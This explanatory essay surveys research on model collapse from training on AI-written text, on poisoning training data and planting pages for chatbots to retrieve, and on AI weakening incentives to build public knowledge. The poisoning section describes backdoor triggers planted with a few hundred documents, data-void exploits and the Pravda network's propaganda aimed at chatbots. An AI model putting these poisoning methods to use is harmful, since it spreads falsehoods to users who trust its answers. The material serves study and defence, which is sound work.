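The text samples were more striking than the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued writing about architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made this worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it strips out unusual wording before any retraining. Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, which preserves more variety. On the other hand, Shumailov and colleagues always continued from their best-performing model, so collapse could be more pronounced in practice. They also tried penalizing repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

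### How variety disappears

The statistical error is easiest to see with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from one and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. It then draws 100 numbers from the new curve, fits another, and continues. The variance measures how spread out the numbers are. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is slightly too small, by a factor of 1 − 1/100 on average:

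expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99ᵗ × original variance

After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so about 37% of the variance is left.

Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays the same, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average holds steady because the variance grows enormously in a few runs while shrinking in nearly all the others. Most runs shrink because the changes multiply, and a quantity that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its starting value. With 100 numbers per generation, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations if the estimates are unbiased, and only about 13% if they come from maximum likelihood. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also concludes,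 more generally, that bias speeds up collapse, so sample sizes must grow faster from one generation to the next to prevent it.

The center of the curve also shifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by a small random amount and no later step corrects these differences. In the unbiased case, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original therefore grows without limit.

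Rare facts disappear in a similar way. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and a model reproduces every frequency perfectly. If the next training corpus is a fresh sample of 1,000 of its documents, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the fact is missing, no later generation can recover it from synthetic text. If it survives, it may appear in one document or in several, and it can still be lost in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. With a larger sample of 10,000 documents, the chance of losing the fact in one generation falls to about one in 22,000. But as long as the sample size stays fixed, every document eventually repeats the same single item, and a fact that began in one document per 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of being that item.

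### Replacing old text or adding to it

In both examples, each generation discards all earlier training data. Developers have little reason to do this, because web archives keep old pages and training corpora have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices using small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) trained on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. Before training the next model, the researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the old. Each generation got worse at predicting the original stories when the old stories were replaced, but later generations did as well as the first or better when the stories accumulated.

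Models in the accumulation experiment trained on more text, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers trained other models on a synthetic collection that grew just as large but contained no old stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original children's stories, so the "real" data were themselves AI-written. Keeping this fixed body of text in the training data still protected the later models.

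A mathematical version of the comparison uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation fits the weights to data that the previous generation's weights produced, plus random noise. If *E* is the error of the first model, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, then after *n* generations

replacement: error = *E* × *n*

accumulation: error = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *E* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64*E*

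After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if each new batch of data replaces the last, and about 1.63 times if the batches accumulate. Accumulation slows the growth because the *n*th batch is only 1/*n* of the data, so its noise moves the fitted weights 1/*n* as much and adds 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. If developers discard the old data but generate ever larger synthetic batches, the error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, reaching about 5.2 times the original after 100 generations and continuing to grow without limit.

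The replacement formula fits an older statistical finding, recounted in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that an estimate made from one round of synthetic data has twice the variance of an estimate from the real data. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthened such results by proving that individual runs almost certainly collapse in these simplified settings unless the data grow fast enough or people retain them.

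Accumulation does not preserve everything. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a program that generates pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but the program seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. Accumulation also takes more computation, since every generation trains on more data than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan et al. (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each generation on a fixed-size subset. Performance declined gradually, with results between those of the two original cases.

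### How one part in a thousand can matter

The results of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) seem to contradict this. They found that a model can collapse when as little as one part in 1,000 of its training data is synthetic, meaning that ever larger training sets stop improving it. The abstract of an earlier version (2024) put the figure at 1%.

The simplest linear case shows why. Suppose the true relationship between two quantities has a slope of 2, but the synthetic data follow a slope of 1.5. A model that cannot tell them apart will settle on an average. If a tenth of the data is synthetic, the fitted slope approaches 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95 as the dataset grows, and it will never reach 2. The remaining error is roughly

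error floor = (synthetic share)² × (mismatch between synthetic and real data)

where the mismatch is the squared difference in slope, here 0.25. With a tenth of the data synthetic, the floor is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. With one part in 1,000, it is a millionth of the mismatch. More data cannot remove that floor, but nobody would notice it until every other source of error had become just as small.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, and because error can stay bounded without reaching zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit over many generations. In their model, synthetic data differ from real data only through the random error of earlier fits, which shrinks as each batch gets larger. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether error keeps falling toward zero as the dataset grows. They assumed the synthetic data are wrong by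 a fixed amount and make up a fixed share of the total.

Which assumption fits the web better depends on the kind of mistake. Random slips in different models' output would partly cancel out in a large corpus, but a misconception that most models share would not. In the earlier comparison of more than 350 models, large models from different companies often made the same mistakes. For shared mistakes, the fixed mismatch is the more realistic assumption, and the share of synthetic text matters more than the size of the corpus.

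### One term for several claims

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the term used for at least four things: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of quirks that earlier models introduced. In a 2025 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer, one of the lead researchers on that project, and others counted eight definitions, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid, such as discarding all the real data.

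Whether a model has collapsed can depend on the definition, so claims that collapse is "inevitable" and claims that it is "avoidable" may describe the same result. Suppose a model's error levels off at 1.6 times that of its first generation. By Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition, it has avoided collapse because its error is bounded. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, call a model collapsed if its error is significantly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the same model might well have collapsed.

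### When contaminated training still works

In most of the theory so far, the supply of real data never grows, but people continue to write. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) examines what happens when each generation trains on a mixture of new human text and the previous model's output, with no labels to tell them apart. It uses a simplified language model that estimates how often each word follows a given context.

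If every round uses *n* samples and a fraction *a* of them is fresh human text, the error eventually settles at

long-run error = first-round error ÷ [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *a*)²]

When all the training text is AI-written, the long-run error is *n* times the original, which is total collapse. When half is AI-written, the error is only a third higher than the original. At 24%, which is about the corrected estimate for the web as a whole, it would be about 6% higher.

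Training on contaminated data can even recover the true distribution exactly. If the human share stays above some fixed level, the samples only need to keep growing from round to round. The human share can also shrink toward zero if it shrinks slowly and the samples grow fast enough. For example, the human share in round *t* could fall in proportion to 1/*t* if the sample size grew in proportion to *t*². Each round would still need more human text than the last, since *t*² × 1/*t* = *t*.

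Keeping all the old data in the training set prevents model quality from collapsing, but without fresh human text, later models can never do better than the first. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove more generally that if the new data contain no information about the truth beyond what the old data held, then some method that uses only the old data would do at least as well as one that also uses the new data.

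In the same framework, whether filtering out AI-written text helps can depend on whether the developer can replace the discarded pages. Suppose half of a corpus is AI-written, and a detector removes 70% of that half along with 5% of the human text. The human share rises from 50% to 76%, but the corpus shrinks to 62.5% of its original size. If the developer can collect enough pages to make up for the loss, the long-run error falls from 1.33 times the original to 1.06 times. If not, the smaller sample raises it to about 1.7 times, which is worse than not filtering. AI-written text also gets harder to detect as models improve, but the text that detectors miss then does less damage because it is closer to human writing.

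These results depend on a fixed truth and on a model far simpler than any chatbot. Real language changes, partly because people pick up phrases from AI. Real models also generalize from one context to another, which could spread an error or correct it.

Wu and colleagues drop another common assumption, that a single model trains on its own output. They represent models and data sources as points in a network, with arrows showing what each model learns from. A source is stable if it does not change, like an archive of human writing or a model that nobody retrains. In their theory, a model collapses if it learns, directly or indirectly, from another model that has no connection to any stable source.

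Suppose model A trains on a human archive and model B trains only on A's output. Neither collapses, even though B never sees human-written text. Now suppose model C trains only on its own output and model D trains on both C's output and the archive. Both collapse, because C's errors grow without limit and D keeps learning them. A model trained on the public web is in a better position than C as long as the web still contains human text. A model can still be inaccurate without collapsing. For example, if a model that is no longer updated is wrong about something, it would pass on the same error in every round of training.

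### A contagion model

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, compares the spread of AI-written text to an epidemic that passes back and forth between text corpora and models. A corpus is infected if it contains enough synthetic text to measurably harm a model trained on it. It infects models, which then produce text that infects other corpora. Corpora recover when filtered, and models recover when retrained on clean data, but both can be infected again.

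As in epidemiology, the outcome depends on whether the reproduction number is above or below 1:

R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

Here β_D and β_M are the monthly rates at which corpora and models become infected, γ_D and γ_M are the rates at which they recover, and μ_D and μ_M are the rates at which they go out of use. The formula takes a square root because a full cycle has two steps, from text to model and back to text. Wang's baseline values give R₀ = √(0.216 × 0.340 / (0.119 × 0.090)) ≈ 2.62, which is above 1, so contamination spreads until it reaches a lasting level. To bring R₀ down to 1 through filtering alone, the recovery rate for corpora would have to rise from about 0.1 a month to about 0.8.

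Wang acknowledges that the baseline values are rough guesses. The infection rate for text comes from six data points on the prevalence of AI text, and the filtering rate is an estimate of detector accuracy multiplied by an estimate of how many platforms use detectors. R₀ is 1.10 in Wang's optimistic scenario and 6.63 in the pessimistic one. The model also treats a corpus as either contaminated or not, while the other research suggests that the effect depends on the proportion of AI text.

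Wang's experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, are more informative than the epidemic model. In each of seven rounds, Wang trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on 2,000 passages, some from new encyclopedia text and the rest written by the previous round's model. The table shows how much higher the final perplexity was than in a chain trained only on human text, where perplexity stayed near 33.5. The table also gives the long-run error that Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula implies for samples of the same size.

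| AI-written share of training text | Wang: extra perplexity after seven rounds | Bakshi and Chakraborty: long-run error relative to the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 93.5 | 2,000 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their shapes are comparable. In both, most of the damage occurs between 75% and 100% AI-written text, so even a modest amount of human text prevents most of it. Wang found the same pattern using Shakespeare instead of encyclopedia text, with an increase of 4 points at 50% and 187 at 100%.

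Wang's statistical test suggests that perplexity was still rising in every chain that contained synthetic text, whereas Bakshi and Chakraborty's model predicts that it will level off. When half the text was AI-written, though, more than three-quarters of the increase came in the first round. Seven rounds are too few to tell a very slow rise from a plateau.

Another experiment tested whether synthetic text does less harm if it comes from several models. When all the training text was AI-written, using five models instead of one reduced the extra perplexity only from 87.6 to 85.6. When half was AI-written, using five models made no detectable difference. All five were copies of GPT-2, so the result may not hold for a mix of text from different companies' models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research in which relying on a few synthetic sources made the resulting model more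 fragile.

### Why checked synthetic data can help

Language models have improved greatly since researchers first warned of model collapse, while developers have used more and more synthetic data. This shows that synthetic data are compatible with rapid progress. AI-written web pages may still be harmful, however, because models might have improved even more without them.

Verification matters most. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and a checking program accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 0.285/(0.285 + 0.07) ≈ 80% are correct, so a model trained on them learns from much better solutions than the first model could produce without the checker. The checker helps as long as it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if it isn't very good. If the two rates were equal, only 30% of the accepted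 solutions would be correct.

Feng et al. (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested whether checking AI output before training on it prevents collapse. They used two tasks, a matrix calculation and news summarization. Training on unchecked output caused collapse in both, and even imperfect verifiers could prevent it. Babakniya (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, developed a theory of how much curation a model needs to keep improving. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a filter on samples labeled good or bad. The filter pulls each generation's estimates back toward the truth, but they trained it only for simple probability distributions, which are much easier to filter than prose.

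Verification is consistent with Bakshi and Chakraborty's proof that models need fresh information, because the checker supplies that information. When a program runs code and rejects it for crashing, the result provides information about the world that the model did not have. People's ratings of answers can provide new information too.

Verifying synthetic text works best where checks are easy and decisive, as with code or mathematics. Calculation can't verify a museum's opening date, so someone has to look it up, and the check is only as reliable as the record they use. Developers who verify synthetic facts therefore still depend on the reliability of the epistemic commons.

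The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of training-data mixtures, found that models learned faster from a mix of ordinary web text and AI-rephrased web pages, but that AI-generated textbook-style passages often made results worse. A likely reason is that a rephrased page takes its facts from a source document, while a newly generated textbook passage takes them from the model's memory.

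Synthetic text can also come from a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", and the student can learn things it would not have learned from its own output. But it may still inherit gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that small students are prone to hallucination and often fail on rarely mentioned facts. The book describes keeping real human data in the corpus as the standard protection against collapse.

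People also filter AI-written text before it reaches the web, since they tend to publish the drafts they like and discard the rest. Bakshi and Chakraborty expect this to suppress poor output. But people may choose a draft because it reads well, which would not remove subtle factual errors.

### Lost variety and added falsehood

A model can lose variety without becoming less truthful. In the example of the 1,000 documents, every surviving document is as accurate as before, but the corpus covers fewer facts. A model can also become less truthful while its output stays just as varied. Suppose a model turns 5% of the true statements it learns into false ones and repeats every false statement it learns. If the first generation trains on entirely true text and each later one trains only on the previous generation's output, about 40% of the tenth generation's statements are false (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If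 half of each generation's training text is instead fresh human writing with an error rate of 2%, the false share levels off at about 11%.

Most of the evidence concerns variety and the ability to predict text. The proofs for normal distributions describe shrinking variance, and the glasses missing from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' pictures are an example of lost detail. In Wang's experiment, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, a measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38 when all the training text was AI-written. Perplexity, the most common measure in these experiments, does not distinguish a true sentence from an equally probable false one. The greater similarity among AI-written web pages is consistent with this research, but it comes from how today's models write and is not evidence that the models have collapsed.

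There is less evidence on whether models also make more false statements. In Shumailov and colleagues' samples, the first model, which had trained on real articles, already dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century, so a false statement in a later generation may not result from collapse. More direct evidence comes from a study that *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic training data, cites to show that fluency and factual accuracy diverge in language models. If models stay fluent while becoming less accurate, readers would have little warning, because a smoothly written false date is harder to notice than a list of jackrabbits.

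Lost variety can also lead to false statements. If synthetic text displaces rare facts from the training corpus, a later model will learn fewer of them, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get such facts wrong. The model will then probably state more falsehoods if it guesses at the missing facts, but not if it has learned to abstain.

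## How are falsehoods planted in training data and search results?

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can try to change either the model or the pages it draws on. Data poisoning changes the model by placing text where it will enter a training corpus. The other method is to publish pages for an AI system to retrieve when somebody asks a question. Poisoned text has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, but removing the effect may then require training a new model. A planted page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, but only until the search engine or the developer blocks it.

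### Why little-covered topics are most exposed

Planted pages have the most influence on topics that few accurate pages cover. Suppose someone plants five false pages on a topic, and a chatbot retrieves five pages at random from all the pages on it. If 1,000 accurate pages cover the topic, the chance of retrieving even one false page is about 2.5%. If only five accurate pages exist, the chatbot almost always retrieves at least one false page, and half the time most of the pages it retrieves are false. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking at random, but ranking helps only if there is a reputable page to put first.

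Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd named such gaps in search coverage "data voids". Some arise from breaking news. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people published claims blaming left-wing groups before official information was available. Other voids are created deliberately, for example when someone coins a term and encourages people to search for it. Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, filled a void of this kind.

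In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots repeat planted content. They set up 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers, or 42% excluding the sites that were hardest for search engines to find. The chatbots gave a warning for only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. Asking skeptical questions helped slightly at most. A list of search results would at least have shown readers that no reputable source covered the topic.

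The 31% applies only to chatbot users who ask about the planted topic, so an attacker must still get people to ask about it.

### How many documents it takes

A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training corpus. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. In the study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

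The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of documents also mattered most when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

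The study tested a narrow trigger, and a false belief is probably harder to plant. A trigger phrase resembles a data void because the corpus contains few or no other examples of how to respond to it. A false claim about vaccines would compete with thousands of accurate documents, and a larger corpus would normally contain more accurate documents. The finding therefore does not mean that 250 documents could change a large model's answers about a well-covered subject, but it is more worrying for obscure subjects.

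### Planting false claims in training data

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on common medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

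To enter training data, an outsider's text must survive the developer's processing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this for text that people post on web pages they do not own. About 3.4% of pages carried such text, 72% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for one openly documented corpus. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts, or one in 750, would succeed. Graf and colleagues note that that rate is twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus, but the comparison assumes that an attacker tries every page in the crawl.

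Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the training text was planted, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, narrowed the gap to 54.0% against 51.3%. It removed more of the effect in larger models, but even the largest was tiny by current standards.

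A falsehood that changes a model's answers may have much less effect on decisions that rely on those answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false fact, and trained matching models on the true versions. In direct tests, the models trained on the false statements preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

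The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fitted the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the matching models. Overall accuracy fell by more, 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mix of true and false answers could point to a third city.

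Direct tests can also miss harm. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases appeared unaffected, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning changed a correct choice to the false capital.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires included the claim that arsonists had been arrested, compared with three of 36 after training on corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral text. Some answers repeated the story without the number. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, about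 11,000 times the poisoned share for Souly and colleagues' largest models, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model retains than of how easily someone could plant a falsehood.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The sites collect stories from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). They published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025.

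Few people seem to read the network's sites. The technology news site The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason to suspect that the sites are meant for AI systems. Another is that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, told Russian officials at a talk in Moscow in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Neither proves what the network's owners intended.

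NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), a study in a Harvard journal, found far less repetition of false claims. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok on one day in April 2025, repeating each question from Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited the network's sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the site to support a false claim.

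The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Three of Alyukov and colleagues' questions concerned widely debunked claims, five came from NewsGuard, and five were about details that only Pravda sites had covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in about 9% of answers to NewsGuard's questions, 12.5% of answers about details only Pravda sites had covered, and no answers about the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find nothing better, not because it has manipulated them. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

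Timing may matter too, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave companies time to respond. In November 2025, a researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two false claims that NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, all in English, so their sample is smaller than it looks.

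The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure claims will supply the only pages on some of them, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people may deliberately create data voids. The disagreement matters more for estimating who is at risk. If only very specific questions lead to the network's pages, most users will never see them, and better coverage of neglected subjects may help more than pursuing propagandists. Nobody has published good data on how often people ask such questions. These audits also provide little evidence about training data, because the chatbots could search the web.

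A chatbot that usually avoids the network can still get worse. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude for NewsGuard in April 2026. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to questions an ordinary user might ask, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media 4% of the time. If that rate had not changed, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more such answers in 20, so the test suggests that Claude got worse but cannot show by how much.

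One of Claude's answers included the claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing a river to avoid the draft, but Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all the country's borders in four years. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that news reports about the Pravda network may have made the problem worse, because links to the network's sites can raise their ranking in search results.

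### Front organizations and fake journalists

Placing a claim in an established outlet gives it more credibility than publishing it on an unknown website. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT. The company banned their accounts.

The Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the front's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and wrote much of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of their claims, which mainly attacked Ukraine, spread widely enough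 to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operators also said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found a Peruvian news report of one event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry.

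The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators' social media comments drew few likes, views or replies.

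OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how widely their stories spread, not how many people believed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI gave the Russian operation a 5, its highest rating so far. It gave the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused, so their own reports are poor evidence of success.

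Other campaigns have reached fewer people. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. Most of the campaign's posts attracted few views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reported that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former Council experts who had never heard of it.

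OpenAI says the October operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. However, OpenAI sees only campaigns that use its products. It has no account to ban when an operator runs a downloadable model on a private computer.

### How developers defend their systems

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda network and other domains under European Union sanctions. General quality filters also discard most planted text, although they weren't designed to. Graf and colleagues recommend treating visitor-posted text separately from a page's main content. Rewriting pages with AI before training is less effective. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds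 of the false or biased claims.

Blocking sites is less useful when the same claims appear elsewhere. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, partly because mainstream outlets also published such material. Language models that judged the text itself did better, but smaller ones often misclassified discussion of a claim as support for it. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's social media posts. Alyukov and colleagues, however, found Copilot still citing the sites that April.

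Checking a model's answers can catch falsehoods that got past the filters. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Retraining is less reliable. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on the true facts, the models answered direct questions correctly again, but the decisions based on their answers did not recover.

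Search engines are inconsistent about warning users when reliable results are scarce, and researchers know little about whether chatbots pass the warnings on. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organizations to fill data voids before propagandists do. This may be especially useful in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect planted material to make up a larger share of what a model learns.

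## Does AI weaken the incentive to produce public knowledge?

Neglected subjects get accurate pages only if somebody writes and updates them. A commons can therefore fail because too few people contribute, even if nobody adds misinformation to it. When a programmer asks a question on a public forum, the answer stays there for everyone who later has the same problem. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else sees it.

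### The Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this concern mathematically. The model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more valuable, and knowing the symptoms is useless to someone who understands no medicine.

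People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds slightly to medical knowledge. The doctor benefits from understanding the patient but hardly at all from the addition to medical knowledge, so even without AI, people make less effort than would be best for everyone. The AI system in the model gives accurate personal advice but adds nothing to general knowledge. It replaces the learning that gave people a private reason to make the effort.

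Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the truth. If *I* people each make an effort *e* and pool what they learn, and each unit of effort adds λ to the stock, then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here Σ² is the uncertainty that each period adds as the world changes, for example through new diseases or financial products. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the stock is 5. If nobody learns anything, the stock falls to about 3.3 in one period. To keep it at 5, people must add 5 units every period, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5.

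More accurate AI advice reduces people's effort to learn, which reduces general knowledge. Learning about one's own case then becomes less useful, so effort falls further. Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the return to it falls by 1%.

When the stock of knowledge, *X*, is close to zero, the return to effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, while the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to *X*². If the stock falls to a quarter of its previous level, the return halves and the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. Whether knowledge recovers depends on whether the elasticity of effort with respect to its return is below 4. With an elasticity of 2, people still make a quarter of their former effort, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only 1/64 of it, and knowledge keeps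 falling toward zero.

When the elasticity of effort with respect to the return to learning is above 4, a community that starts above a tipping point settles at a high level of knowledge, and one that starts below it ends up with none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy the high level disappears and every community ends up with no knowledge. When the elasticity is below 4, knowledge always recovers to some positive level, but more accurate AI lowers that level, toward zero as the advice approaches perfection. An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, because a 10% fall in the return to learning would have to reduce effort by more than a third.

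As AI becomes more accurate, welfare can rise at first but eventually falls. Each gain in accuracy helps less than the last because the advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less remains. One person can't prevent this by giving up AI, since they would lose good advice and add almost nothing to general knowledge.

Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model. The same effort then adds more to general knowledge, which makes further effort more worthwhile and lowers the tipping point. But the protection grows slowly, because the critical accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

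### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

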